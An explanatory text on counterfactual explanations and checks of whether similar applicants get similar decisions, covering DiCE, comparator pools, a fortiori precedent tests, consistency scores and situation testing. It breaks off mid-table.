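DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) generates a set of altered records together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, choose $k$ records $c_1,\dots,c_k$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}(f(c_i),y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

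The first term penalises records that don't get the desired decision $y$, and the second penalises distance from the original record $x$. The determinant in the last term rewards variety. For two records at distance $d$, it equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is zero if they are identical. On the scaled sum, Ana's record with an income of 3.2 is at distance 1 from her record with a debt of 8, so the determinant for this pair is 0.75. For two records that differ from Ana's only in income, one with 3.2 and the other with 3.3, it is 0.36.

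DiCE starts from random records and adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps. It then undoes small numerical changes as long as the decision stays reversed. Users can limit the range of an attribute or stop DiCE from changing it.

Which features a counterfactual may change should depend on its purpose. Advice to an applicant should hold race and sex fixed, but a fairness check should let them vary. DiCE found that a model would have granted bail to one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal cases, if the defendant had been white. The model would also have granted bail if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. DiCE could find the first counterfactual only because race was allowed to vary, and Mothilal and colleagues note that it raises questions about racial bias in the model.

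### Choosing the comparator pool

A neighbour's "decision" can mean several things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the nearest unlike neighbour as the closest training record for which the classifier predicts a different class. The record describes a real person, but the decision is the classifier's prediction and may never have been made about them in practice.

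Suppose again that a loan officer refused Ben, although the present classifier would accept the same record. If the pool contains past human decisions, the lender refused both Ana and Ben, and the pair looks consistent. If it contains the classifier's own outputs, Ben is Ana's nearest unlike neighbour. If its labels record whether people repaid their loans, Ben is missing from the pool, because the lender never learned whether he would have repaid.

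- **Past human decisions** show whether the lender treated Ana as it treated earlier applicants. A difference may reflect a change of policy, so the dates matter.
- **Training labels** often record what happened later, such as repayment or re-arrest. They help in judging whether a prediction was reasonable, but say nothing about how anyone was treated. In hiring, the labels may themselves be past human decisions.
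- **The deployed classifier's outputs** show whether the current program is consistent. The checker can run it on old records, but the results are decisions that those applicants never received.

For Ana's complaint, the best pool is probably the final decisions the lender sent under the same policy and the same version of the classifier, including any where staff overrode the classifier. The classifier's outputs can then help locate the cause of an inconsistency. If the outputs for two applicants agree but the final decisions differ, the difference arose after the classifier ran.

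Access also limits which cases can be shown. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, points out that the records must still be available and that the checker must be allowed to show them. Removing names may not make a record anonymous, since a combination of details such as birth date and location can identify a person. An auditor inside the lender may be able to read Ben's file even if Ana can't.

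### Distant neighbours, impossible people and selective evidence

Real neighbours are plausible by definition, but they may differ too much from the case being explained to be useful. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of records with opposite outcomes in 20 widely used datasets. In nearly all of them, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed on only one or two attributes. In a German credit dataset, almost every pair differed on more than four. Treating numbers within 1% of each other as equal made little difference.

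These are percentages of all pairs, so a particular applicant may still have a close unlike neighbour. But Warren, Smyth and Keane note in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that even the nearest unlike neighbour may be too distant to explain a decision well. Such a distant case is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because any of its differences from the applicant might justify the different decision. The checker should then report that no close comparison exists.

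Generated records can be as close to the original as the classifier's boundary allows, but they may describe impossible or unlikely people. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one of DiCE's suggestions for a higher predicted income was to become a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The classifier's answer for an altered record may also be unreliable if few people in the training data resemble it. Brughmans and colleagues describe an applicant who raises her income by the suggested $8,000 but is refused by a newer model when she returns to the bank.

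Even genuine files can mislead if someone chooses which ones to show. The lender could defend Ana's refusal by showing only Cem and Dana, and Ana could attack it by showing only Ben and Eli. The checker should therefore also fix the comparator pool and the retrieval rule in advance, and report everyone the rule returns.

### Classifiers built to mislead the search

Someone can also deliberately design a classifier so that its counterfactuals mislead. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagine a lender who wants to favour men, and an auditor who compares how far refused men and refused women are from their counterfactuals.

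Many searches, including DiCE's, improve a candidate record in small steps and stop when no small step helps. Where they stop depends on where they start, and there may be a better answer elsewhere. Slack and colleagues trained classifiers to exploit this. When the search started from applicants' actual records, it stopped at similar distances for both groups, so the classifier looked fair. But after a small change to the favoured group's records, such as half a year in one man's age, the search found much closer counterfactuals for that group.

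Across datasets on loans and violent crime, the changes needed by the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the classifiers lost no accuracy. The manipulation worked on four methods, including DiCE and the search by Wachter and colleagues. The explanations became more robust when the search started from slightly randomised records, when it could change fewer attributes, and when the classifiers were simpler.

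An auditor can also test many small changes to each record directly, instead of relying on the result of a single search. Comparing the final decisions on similar real cases avoids this trick, but it requires the lender to hand over complete files.

### Similar people, different explanations

Even a search that isn't designed to mislead can give similar people different explanations. Ana and Dana are both two points short. On the scaled sum, earning €200 more, owing €2,000 less and spending another year in the job count as equally large changes. A search with random starting points could therefore return a higher income for Ana and a lower debt for Dana, even though the lender would have treated them alike.

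Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Fairness and Robustness of Contrasting Explanations*, slightly alter a record and measure how far its counterfactual moves. For a linear classifier with $d$ attributes, they add random noise with a variance of 1 to each attribute and find the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance. The expected squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals is $d-1$, which they interpret as a "curse of dimensionality".

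This result is less serious than it sounds, because the noise moves the record by an expected squared distance of $d$, so the two counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the two records. A switch from one attribute to another is a more serious problem, and Artelt and Hammer warn that it can happen when the search adds up absolute differences.

They recommend accepting only plausible counterfactuals, from regions where the training data are dense enough. This helped in all their experiments, but by very different amounts. With one type of classifier, the median distance between the two counterfactuals fell from 10.2 to 1.9 on wine data, but only from 53.7 to 48.8 on handwritten digits.

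*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two refused applicants with comparable finances. One is told to earn 10,000 more, and the other to add a co-signer and improve their credit score. The paper's method generates a shared list of up to five changes, and each person picks the smallest one that works for them. It is also designed to make the list work for similar proportions of two protected groups and to give both groups the same number of effective options.

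A shared list makes advice more even, but it could also make an unfair classifier look fair. Ezzeddine and colleagues therefore first train their classifiers to be fair. Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, likewise treats fair explanations and fair decisions as separate requirements. If Ana and Dana get different advice, the checker should examine the search before concluding that the lender is inconsistent.

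### Classifiers that do not decide by neighbours

Dodge's main objection is that showing similar cases misdescribes how most classifiers work. A nearest-neighbour classifier decides by comparing a case with similar records, so showing those records describes its reasoning. The invented lender's formula doesn't use Ben's or Cem's records when it scores Ana. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a data science competition platform, nearest-neighbour methods had no category of their own and could account for at most 3.3% of responses.

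The mismatch can produce explanations that contradict the predictions they are meant to explain. In earlier work on reoffending predictions, Dodge and colleagues explained each prediction by reporting what had happened to people with identical attributes. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the model predicted.

This objection is convincing when neighbours are used to explain a classifier's reasoning. But a consistency check only tests whether similar people received similar decisions, which doesn't depend on how the classifier reached them.

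The 16% figure bears on whether the predictions were right, because the conflict was between the predictions and the labels, which recorded whether people reoffended. It is not itself evidence of unequal treatment, since a model with fixed rules gives identical records identical predictions.

Dodge also objects that records about people nearly always leave something out. This does affect consistency checks, because a missing attribute can change who counts as a neighbour, as housing did for Ben. A chess position contains everything relevant to the next move, but an insurer's file may omit a driver's drinking or appetite for risk, so two drivers with almost identical files may be much less alike than they appear.

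### Language models explaining their own decisions

If the classifier is a language model, a checker can ask it what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four attributes. They obtained each model's prediction for every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any decision. They then asked the models for counterfactuals and checked each one in a fresh conversation.

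When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the changes nearly always reversed the decision but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reversed the decision every time, but on heart disease its changes exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by, on average, half the largest possible distance between two records. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it set every attribute to its maximum in 46% of cases.

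When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, the average share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36% on the income task. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. For the model examined most closely, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals still failed under all 50 wordings of the prediction task.

These models are more than a year old, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines the effect of model size and compares the parts of a text that a model edits with the evidence that human annotators marked as important.

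If a language model rejected Ana and generated the explanation that a debt of €9,000 would have been enough for approval, the checker should submit her record with that debt in a new conversation before giving her that explanation.

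## Comparing the cases attribute by attribute

After finding real cases to compare with Ana's, the checker looks for what each accepted person had that Ana lacked. Suppose the comparator pool now includes a seventh file, for Gus, who earns €2,900 a month, owes €11,000 and has spent three years in the job. The lender's formula gives Gus a score of 24, but a member of staff overrode the program and approved the loan. The table compares Ana with everyone the lender accepted, with money in thousands of euros.

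| Attribute | Ana (refused) | Ben | Eli | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3.0 | 3.2, favours Ben | 3.0, equal | 3.6, favours Fay | 2.9, favours Ana |
| Debt | 10 | 10, equal | 9, favours Eli | 14, favours Ana | 11, favours Ana |
| Years in job | 4 | 4, equal | 6, favours Eli | 5, favours Fay | 3, favours Ana |

To mark who benefits from a difference, the checker needs to know whether a higher value of each attribute helps or hurts an applicant. Here, higher income and more years in the job help, and more debt hurts. Every attribute should have a row, even where the values are equal, because choosing which rows to include can make two people look more or less alike. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) notes that in many models of legal argument, similarities and differences can be strategically emphasised or downplayed.

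In each column, the checker looks for differences that favour the accepted person and asks whether they are legitimate reasons for the decision. Ben's only advantage is an extra €200 of monthly income, which is a legitimate reason because income is relevant to repayment. But if the lender had refused a second applicant with exactly Ben's record, income could not fully explain the decision.

If the lender used the postcode penalty imagined earlier, a checker who considers postcode irrelevant could keep its row for information but mark it as favouring nobody.

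### The test from legal precedent

Nothing in Gus's column favours Gus. Ana earned more, owed less and had been in the job longer, yet the lender accepted Gus and refused Ana. Lawyers call the reasoning behind Ana's complaint *a fortiori*: if a weaker case succeeded, a stronger one should succeed too. John Horty built a formal theory of precedent on this idea, and van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, apply it to the kind of data used to train classifiers. The central definition is

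$$G \preceq F \quad \text{if and only if} \quad G(d) \preceq F(d) \ \text{ for every attribute } d$$

$G(d)$ and $F(d)$ are two people's values for attribute $d$, and $\preceq$ means "is no more favourable to acceptance than". If the lender accepted $G$, and $G(d) \preceq F(d)$ for every attribute, the lender has to accept $F$ too, because refusing $F$ would conflict with accepting $G$. The condition $G(d) \preceq F(d)$ holds on all three rows when $G$ is Gus and $F$ is Ana.

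The test needs neither a distance measure nor weights. On the scaled sum used earlier, Gus is twice as far from Ana as Ben is, but Gus's file is much stronger evidence of inconsistency than Ben's. Any score that rises with income and years in the job and falls with debt will put Ana above Gus, so no threshold could accept Gus and refuse Ana. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for attributes that are either present or absent. They show that a set of past decisions is free of conflict exactly when some classifier that respects the agreed directions could have made all of them.

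Ana might also complain that Fay got a loan while owing €4,000 more. The two decisions don't conflict, because Fay earns more and has been in the job longer. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) turns disputes like this into a game with fixed moves. Ana's side could cite Fay as a precedent for acceptance. The lender could reply that Ana is worse on income and years in the job, and Ana's side could answer that her lower debt compensates.

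Under the lender's formula, Ana's lower debt doesn't compensate for Fay's higher income and extra year. Fay gains eight points over Ana on those two attributes, while Ana gains only four on debt. If each €1,000 of debt took off more than two points instead of one, Ana would score higher. The result depends on the weights, so the checker has to ask whether they are reasonable and whether the lender applied them to everyone. Winning the game is not enough, because its rules let a player claim compensation without naming any attribute, which amounts to saying that the differences don't matter.

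Conflicts also cause trouble for later applicants. Suppose someone applies with an income of €2,950, a debt of €10,500 and three and a half years in the job. The lender should accept them because their record is stronger than Gus's, but should also refuse them because it is weaker than Ana's. The test cannot show which of the earlier decisions was wrong. Ana's refusal followed the formula but Gus's acceptance did not, so the checker should start by asking the member of staff why they overrode the program.

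### Pairs the test cannot settle

The seven files contain twelve pairs of one accepted and one refused applicant. Only the decisions on Gus and Ana conflict. In four pairs, the accepted person is at least as strong on every attribute. In the other seven, each person is better on something, so the test is inconclusive. These seven include Gus's pairs with Cem and Dana. Cem and Dana both scored higher than Gus, but Cem owes €1,000 more and Dana earns €100 a month less.

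Undecided cases are common in larger datasets too. Peters and colleagues examined about 3,500 customers of a telecommunications company, some of whom had switched to a competitor. For about 31% of the customers, no other customer's record settled the outcome. Adding attributes tends to leave more cases undecided, since the weaker applicant may be better on any of the new ones. A check that finds no conflicts may therefore have compared very few people.

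### Agreeing on the directions

The test also depends heavily on the direction assigned to each attribute. Van Woerkom and colleagues set the directions automatically, using two statistical methods. One measured each attribute's correlation with the outcome separately, and the other fitted all the attributes together. They applied both methods to a similar set of telecommunications records, and 59% of the cases were consistent with the first method's directions and 96% with the second's.

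Some attributes have no fixed direction. Van Woerkom and colleagues also used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance helps some applicants and hurts others. Although one fixed rule determined every outcome, the two methods found only 71% and 49% of the cases consistent.

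Assigning a direction to a protected attribute can hide unequal treatment. When van Woerkom and colleagues analysed data on reoffending, they treated being male as a sign of higher risk, as the statistics suggested. Suppose a program rates a man as high risk and a woman with an otherwise identical record as low risk. If being male counts towards higher risk, the test finds no conflict, because the difference in sex can account for the different ratings. Someone checking for sex discrimination should therefore leave sex out of the test.

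### What a conflict can reveal

A conflict may also disappear once the checker has the full record. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) tested COMPAS, a US program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The test used records for more than 11,000 people in Florida, with five attributes such as age and number of previous offences. With the directions chosen by hand, at most 3% of the general reoffending scores were consistent.

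They think missing attributes are the most likely cause. In their example, a 25-year-old with two previous offences gets a lower risk score than a 30-year-old with one. The apparent conflict disappears if the older person has a worse drug problem, which COMPAS takes into account but the public dataset leaves out. Similarly, Gus may have had a guarantor whom the file doesn't mention.

The test was more useful when van Woerkom and colleagues had the main inputs. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision, based mainly on its risk scores. With the original risk scores, 84% of the recommendations were consistent, but after the scores were converted to a scale from 1 to 10, 100% were. The conversion should keep scores in order, so it shouldn't have removed any conflicts. They found that a score of 0.14 had become a 7 for one person, while a lower score of 0.11 had become an 8 for another. Through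 the test, they had found an error in a dataset that researchers had been using for years.

### Decisions and outcomes

The precedent test makes sense for decisions, but not for outcomes such as reoffending, where a conflict between two cases doesn't mean that anyone was treated inconsistently. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues applied the test to 5,873 COMPAS records labelled by whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% were consistent. One 49-year-old woman with no previous offences reoffended, which put her in conflict with 2,296 people who did not reoffend, although their records looked at least as risky.

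Van Woerkom and colleagues then reduced the data to age and previous offences. With the real outcomes, 4% of the records were consistent. When they replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a short fixed rule, all of them were.

The amount of inconsistency found also depends on how it is counted. Van Woerkom and colleagues count everyone involved in at least one conflict, so a single unusual case can make thousands look inconsistent. The percentages from Peters and colleagues match the smallest share of records one would have to remove to end all conflicts. This share was 21% in their sample of 6,000 COMPAS records, 17% for US Supreme Court cases and zero for a payment fraud dataset. Among the seven loan files, the first method counts two people, Ana and Gus, while the second counts one, because removing either file ends the conflict.

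Peters and colleagues also propose giving each precedent a measure of authority, so that explanations cite well-supported cases. One version takes the records that are at least as strong as the precedent for its outcome and calculates the share that received that outcome. This share is a poor guide to which decision was the exception. Gus gets 0.75, because the lender also accepted Ben and Eli, who both have stronger records, while Ana gets only 0.67.

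### Finding the attribute that sets a person apart

When several accepted neighbours differ from a refused person in different ways, the checker may want to know which attribute best separates them from that person. In *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) treat the neighbours' attribute values as arguments against the values in the refused person's record. Their example uses six people from Adult, a dataset of US census records. The classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and a prediction of a lower income counts as a refusal.

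| Person | Employer | Education | Race | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under review | Local government | Bachelor's | Black | low |
| Neighbour 1 | Private | Bachelor's | White | high |
| Neighbour 2 | Local government | High school | White | high |
| Neighbour 3 | Local government | Bachelor's | White | high |
| Neighbour 4 | Private | Master's | White | high |
| Neighbour 5 | Local government | Master's | White | high |

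Every value in the table starts with a weight of 1. If a neighbour with the opposite prediction has a different employer, all of that neighbour's values attack "local government" in the record under review. Education and race work in the same way. The strength of an attack is

$$\pi(b,a) = \frac{\text{number of neighbours who have value } b \text{ and differ on the attribute of } a}{k}$$

Here, $a$ is the attacked value, $b$ is the attacking value and $k = 5$ is the number of neighbours. Two neighbours, the first and the fourth, work for a private employer. Both are White, so "private" and "White" each attack "local government" with a strength of 2/5. One of the two has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's, so each degree attacks with a strength of 1/5.

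Waller and colleagues then update the weights repeatedly:

$$s_{n+1}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_b \pi(b,a)\, s_n(b)}$$

$s_n(a)$ is the weight of value $a$ after $n$ steps, counting the starting weight of 1 as the first. The attacks on "local government" total 1.2, so its weight falls to 1/2.2, or 0.45. Some neighbours also have values that appear in the record under review, such as a bachelor's degree. As those values lose weight, their attacks weaken and the other weights recover slightly. The calculation stops when the weights barely change.

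| Value under review | Neighbours who differ | Total attack at first | Weight after one update | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 2 of 5 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bachelor's | 3 of 5 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Black | 5 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The value with the lowest final weight, here being Black, is the method's suggested reason for the different prediction. In this example, the initial total attack is three times the share of neighbours who differ, because each neighbour has three attributes to attack with, so a simple count would have given the same order. Neighbour 3 is even clearer evidence, since that person matches the one under review on everything except race. The method is more useful when no neighbour matches so closely.

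### Results on census and bank data

Waller and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the Adult data and examined everyone in the remaining 20% whom it predicted to have a low income. They sorted numbers such as age into bands and found each person's five nearest neighbours by counting the attributes that differed.

Of these 7,252 people, 70% were consistent with their neighbours, meaning that all five neighbours also had a low prediction. Being female had the lowest weight, sometimes tied with other values, for 595 people (8.2%). Being male had the lowest weight for 130 (1.8%), although men made up 62% of the low earners in the full dataset. The method singled out being Black in 245 cases and being White in 86, although 84% of the low earners were White.

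The second dataset, Bank Marketing, records whether a bank's customers opened a term deposit, a savings account with a fixed term. Waller and colleagues treated a prediction that someone would open one as the negative result. Only 21% of the 1,253 people with this prediction were consistent with their neighbours. The method singled out being under 25 or over 60 in 8.9% of cases, and being between those ages in 1.1%. The figures for marital status were close together, at 5.4% for single people, 4.7% for married people and about 4% for divorced people. It is hard to call any of this unfair treatment, because nobody is obviously worse off when a bank expects them to open a term deposit.

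### Why singling out an attribute does not prove it was the cause

The method can't show that people received a low prediction unfairly because they were female or male, although Waller and colleagues interpret the results for sex this way. Whenever at least one neighbour has the opposite prediction and a different record, some value must end up with the lowest weight, so the method will identify a value as the reason even if the prediction was justified.

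The method may also pick out an attribute that the classifier never used. Suppose the person in the example worked 20 hours a week, all five neighbours worked 40, and the classifier used only hours. Race and hours would tie for the lowest weight if the records included hours, but the method would pick out race alone if they didn't. When Waller and colleagues planted a bias, the method found it whenever any neighbour had the opposite prediction. But they already knew that the planted attribute alone decided the predictions.

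The attacks also have no direction. Neighbour 2 finished only high school and still got a high prediction. The method treats this as evidence that the bachelor's degree may have lowered the prediction for the person under review. In a table with directions, the degree would count in that person's favour and make Neighbour 2's high prediction harder to justify.

The method can also miss a cause that involves two attributes together. In *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that predicted a low income for every Black woman. The method by Waller and colleagues scored zero on every measure of how well it detected this bias, because it looks for single attributes. A Black woman's neighbours who were predicted to have high incomes could include Black men and White women, so neither race nor sex alone would separate her from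 all of them.

Ayoobi and colleagues also suggest asking whether any group of neighbours is large enough, whether it contains enough people from both inside and outside the protected group, and whether it leaves out anyone whose record lies between those of two people in it. Five neighbours will often be too few to meet the first two conditions.

Changing the entry for race in a record and rerunning the classifier would show whether it used race directly, but not whether race had an effect through other attributes.

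### What a reviewer can see in the comparison

A method that flags a possible problem can still be useful if someone then reads the comparison. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, which withholds a classifier's prediction and passes it to a human reviewer when the prediction is uncertain or looks unfair. IFAC first looks for groups that the classifier seems to treat worse, and then uses situation testing, which compares outcomes among a person's neighbours inside and outside a protected group.

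Lenders and colleagues distinguish sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, from legally grounded ones, such as education and employment status. In a dataset of US incomes, IFAC flagged two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. The classifier had predicted low incomes for both, while many of the ten most similar White men had high incomes. The two cases would look alike in a summary of the results.

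Many of the men in the first woman's comparison had more education and worked longer hours, which are legitimate advantages under the precedent test. Lenders and colleagues conclude that a reviewer could reasonably keep her low prediction. The second woman's comparators matched her on education, working hours and the other legally grounded attributes. They had no legitimate advantage over her, so a reviewer could override the prediction.

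A person doesn't see every flagged case, because IFAC can reverse a prediction automatically if it looks both unfair and uncertain. If the first woman's prediction had been uncertain enough, IFAC might have changed it without anyone noticing the difference in hours.

The reviewer in these examples is imaginary, since Lenders and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also compare the women's predicted incomes with the men's actual incomes. If the classifier underestimates everyone in management, its predictions for the men might be low too. A reviewer should run the men's records through the same classifier before concluding that it treated the second woman differently.

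## Measuring consistency across many neighbours

Any fixed threshold separates people who are almost identical, so a single split pair such as Ana and Ben is weak evidence of unfair treatment. A large pool will contain many such pairs even if the lender has treated everyone fairly.

A complaint about fairness still needs a comparison. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who is rejected by one university and graduates with distinction from another. The degree may show that the first university made a mistake. The student has a stronger case that the rejection was unfair if that university admitted a friend from the same school who had lower grades.

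Ben-David and colleagues argue that a limited set of people and decisions should always be enough to prove unfairness to individuals. Two people are enough to prove a violation of Dwork and colleagues' condition, and adding applicants to the pool cannot cancel that evidence. But if the rule is that two groups must have equal acceptance rates, adding or removing one applicant can make the rates equal or unequal, so no small set of applicants can prove a violation.

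They also want the evidence to show who has grounds to complain. Under Dwork's condition, the gap between Ana and Ben is a fault, but the condition doesn't identify which of them the lender mistreated. They suggest another rule that does identify the person and also permits cut-offs like the lender's. Under this rule, nobody whose record lies between those of accepted people should be refused. Suppose the lender had accepted two applicants with Ana's debt and years in the job, one earning €2,800 a month and the other €3,200. Ana, who earns €3,000, could then complain. The lender's formula never produces this conflict, because anyone between two people who score at least 30 also scores at least 30.

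In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) argue for comparing a person with many others, because a single contrast may be an exception rather than part of a pattern and doesn't show how far chance could explain the difference.

### The consistency score

The consistency score summarises how often people receive the same decision as their nearest neighbours. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, gives this formula and credits the measure to *Learning Fair Representations*, a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues:

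$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\hat{y}_j\right|$$

The classifier makes decisions about $n$ people, and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if it accepts person $i$ and 0 if it refuses them. $N_k(i)$ is the set of that person's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is five by default. For yes-or-no decisions, the score is the share of a person's neighbours who received the same decision as that person, averaged over all $n$ people.

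The table gives this share for the six original applicants, with three neighbours each. It leaves out Gus, who got a loan only because a member of staff overrode the program.

| Applicant | Decision | Same decision, scaled sum | Same decision, raw sum (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | refused | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Ben | accepted | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Cem | refused | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Dana | refused | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
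| Eli | accepted | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Fay | accepted | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Consistency score** | | **0.44** | **0.33** |

Ben, Cem and Dana are equally far from Eli on the scaled sum, but only two of them can be included among Eli's nearest neighbours. The table uses Ben and Cem. With Cem and Dana instead, the score would be 0.39.

Both scores are low, even though the lender applied one formula to all six people, because the pool is tiny and everyone in it is close to the threshold. A lender whose applicants are mostly far from the threshold will get a higher score than one with many applicants near it, even if both use the same formula. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two classifiers on the same people than for judging one classifier by itself.

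Small differences in the calculation can also change the score. If the search returns each person as their own nearest neighbour, the score rises because each decision is partly compared with itself. An older page of AIF360's documentation has a formula that doesn't divide the neighbours' total by $k$ before comparing it with the person's own decision. With five neighbours, that formula gives a score of 1 to a classifier that refuses everyone but 0.2 to one that accepts everyone.

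### What the average hides

The lender scores 0.44 on the scaled sum even though none of Ben's neighbours received the same decision as Ben. A large dataset can also have a good score when some people's decisions differ from those of all their neighbours. With 1,000 people and five neighbours each, a score of 0.95 could mean that 250 people each differ from one neighbour, or that 50 people differ from all five. The score would be the same even if all 50 belonged to one ethnic group.

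In 2025, Waller and colleagues proposed counting the people whom a classifier treats inconsistently. The count depends on how many neighbours must agree. In their earlier work on census data, a person was consistent only if all five neighbours had the same prediction. By that standard, all six loan applicants are inconsistent on both distance measures. If agreement with most neighbours is enough, only Ben, Eli and Fay are inconsistent on the scaled sum, but all six are still inconsistent on the raw sum.

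Their Individual Consistency eXplorer (ICX) is a dashboard that lets a checker move between summary measures of consistency and individual people's records. According to PyPI's page *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, users can choose how to group attribute values and measure distances, and ICX then computes five measures of consistency. They can also view one person's record beside those of the most similar people. In the loan example, a checker would notice that Ben was accepted while three similar applicants were refused, and then see that his extra income explains the difference.

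### Refusing everyone

In fairdo, another toolkit, a higher consistency score is taken to indicate more fairness. On that reading, a lender that refused everyone would be perfectly fair, because all neighbours would receive the same decision. This is Fleisher's universal rejection case, mentioned earlier, in which a college turns down every applicant.

In Fleisher's second example, the makers of a program that predicts reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's risk score without any justification. The gaps between people stay the same, so similar people still get similar scores, but everyone is worse off. The lender could likewise take four points off every applicant's score. Eli, who has the highest score, would drop from 33 to 29, so the lender would refuse all six applicants, and the consistency score would rise from 0.44 to 1.

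Fleisher concludes that treating similar people similarly is at best necessary for fairness. He finds it natural for a rejected student to call the treatment in these cases unfair, though one could argue that it is unjust or harmful without being unfair. Either way, someone who checked only for consistency would miss the problem.

Even one extra refusal can improve the score. If the lender turned Ben down too, the score on the scaled sum would rise from 0.44 to 0.67, although Ben would lose a loan and nobody would gain anything.

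Ben-David and colleagues give a general version with a group of similar people, only one of whom is accepted. In a group of 100, the 99 refused people can all point to the accepted one, so 99% of the group have a complaint. But only 1% of the decisions would have to change to make the group consistent, because refusing the accepted person too would remove every complaint. Since a classifier can become more consistent by refusing more people, a checker should report acceptance rates and errors alongside consistency, and look at who lost out when a new version scores higher.

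### Situation testing

The consistency score doesn't distinguish between a refused woman whose accepted neighbours are all men and one whose accepted neighbours are a mixture. Situation testing does. The name comes from a legal method in which investigators send people who are alike except for, say, sex or race to apply for the same job or flat. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted the idea to existing records. To test whether Ana's sex made a difference, a checker would do the following:

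1. Split the comparator pool into women and men.
2. Choose a distance measure that ignores both sex and the decision.
3. Find the $k$ women and the $k$ men nearest to Ana, not counting Ana.
4. Calculate the share of each group that the lender refused.
5. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's, and flag Ana's case if the difference exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

Suppose the lender refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 5 of the 15 nearest men. The refusal rates are 60% and 33%, a difference of 27 percentage points. The checker would flag this case under the threshold of zero that Alvarez and Ruggieri use in their experiments. A court or regulator might set a higher threshold.

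Luong and colleagues train a second classifier on the flagged and unflagged records to find out what kinds of people face discrimination. They also reverse the flagged decisions before training a new classifier on the records, so that it doesn't learn to repeat them.

Alvarez and Ruggieri call a flagged case potential discrimination, because someone still has to argue the claim in court and the decision-maker may be able to justify the difference.

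### Chance and the number of neighbours

A difference of 27 points between groups of 15 could easily be an accident. To allow for this, Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a lower bound for the true difference:

$$(p_1-p_2) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{k}}$$

Here, $p_1$ is the refusal rate among the nearest women and $p_2$ is the rate among the nearest men. Using 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. In the example, the lower bound is −0.02, so the lender could be treating the two groups equally. If the same rates came from 30 women and 30 men, the bound would be 0.06 and the difference would be statistically significant.

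The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If the lender refused all three women and none of the three men, the square root is zero and the lower bound is a difference of 100 percentage points, which leaves no room for uncertainty. But randomly assigning three refusals among the six people would give all three to the women one time in 20. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples.

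Testing many people also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a checker who tests 1,700 women should expect about 85 of them, even if the lender treated women and men alike. A gap that a checker found by searching the whole pool for the largest gaps is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap in a complaint that Ana brought herself.

Larger groups reduce the role of chance but include people less like Ana. Alvarez and Ruggieri show this effect with 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and an invented bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank doesn't use sex, but the women tend to have lower salaries and balances. The table gives the results of ordinary situation testing.

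| Neighbours in each group | Women flagged | Flagged and statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
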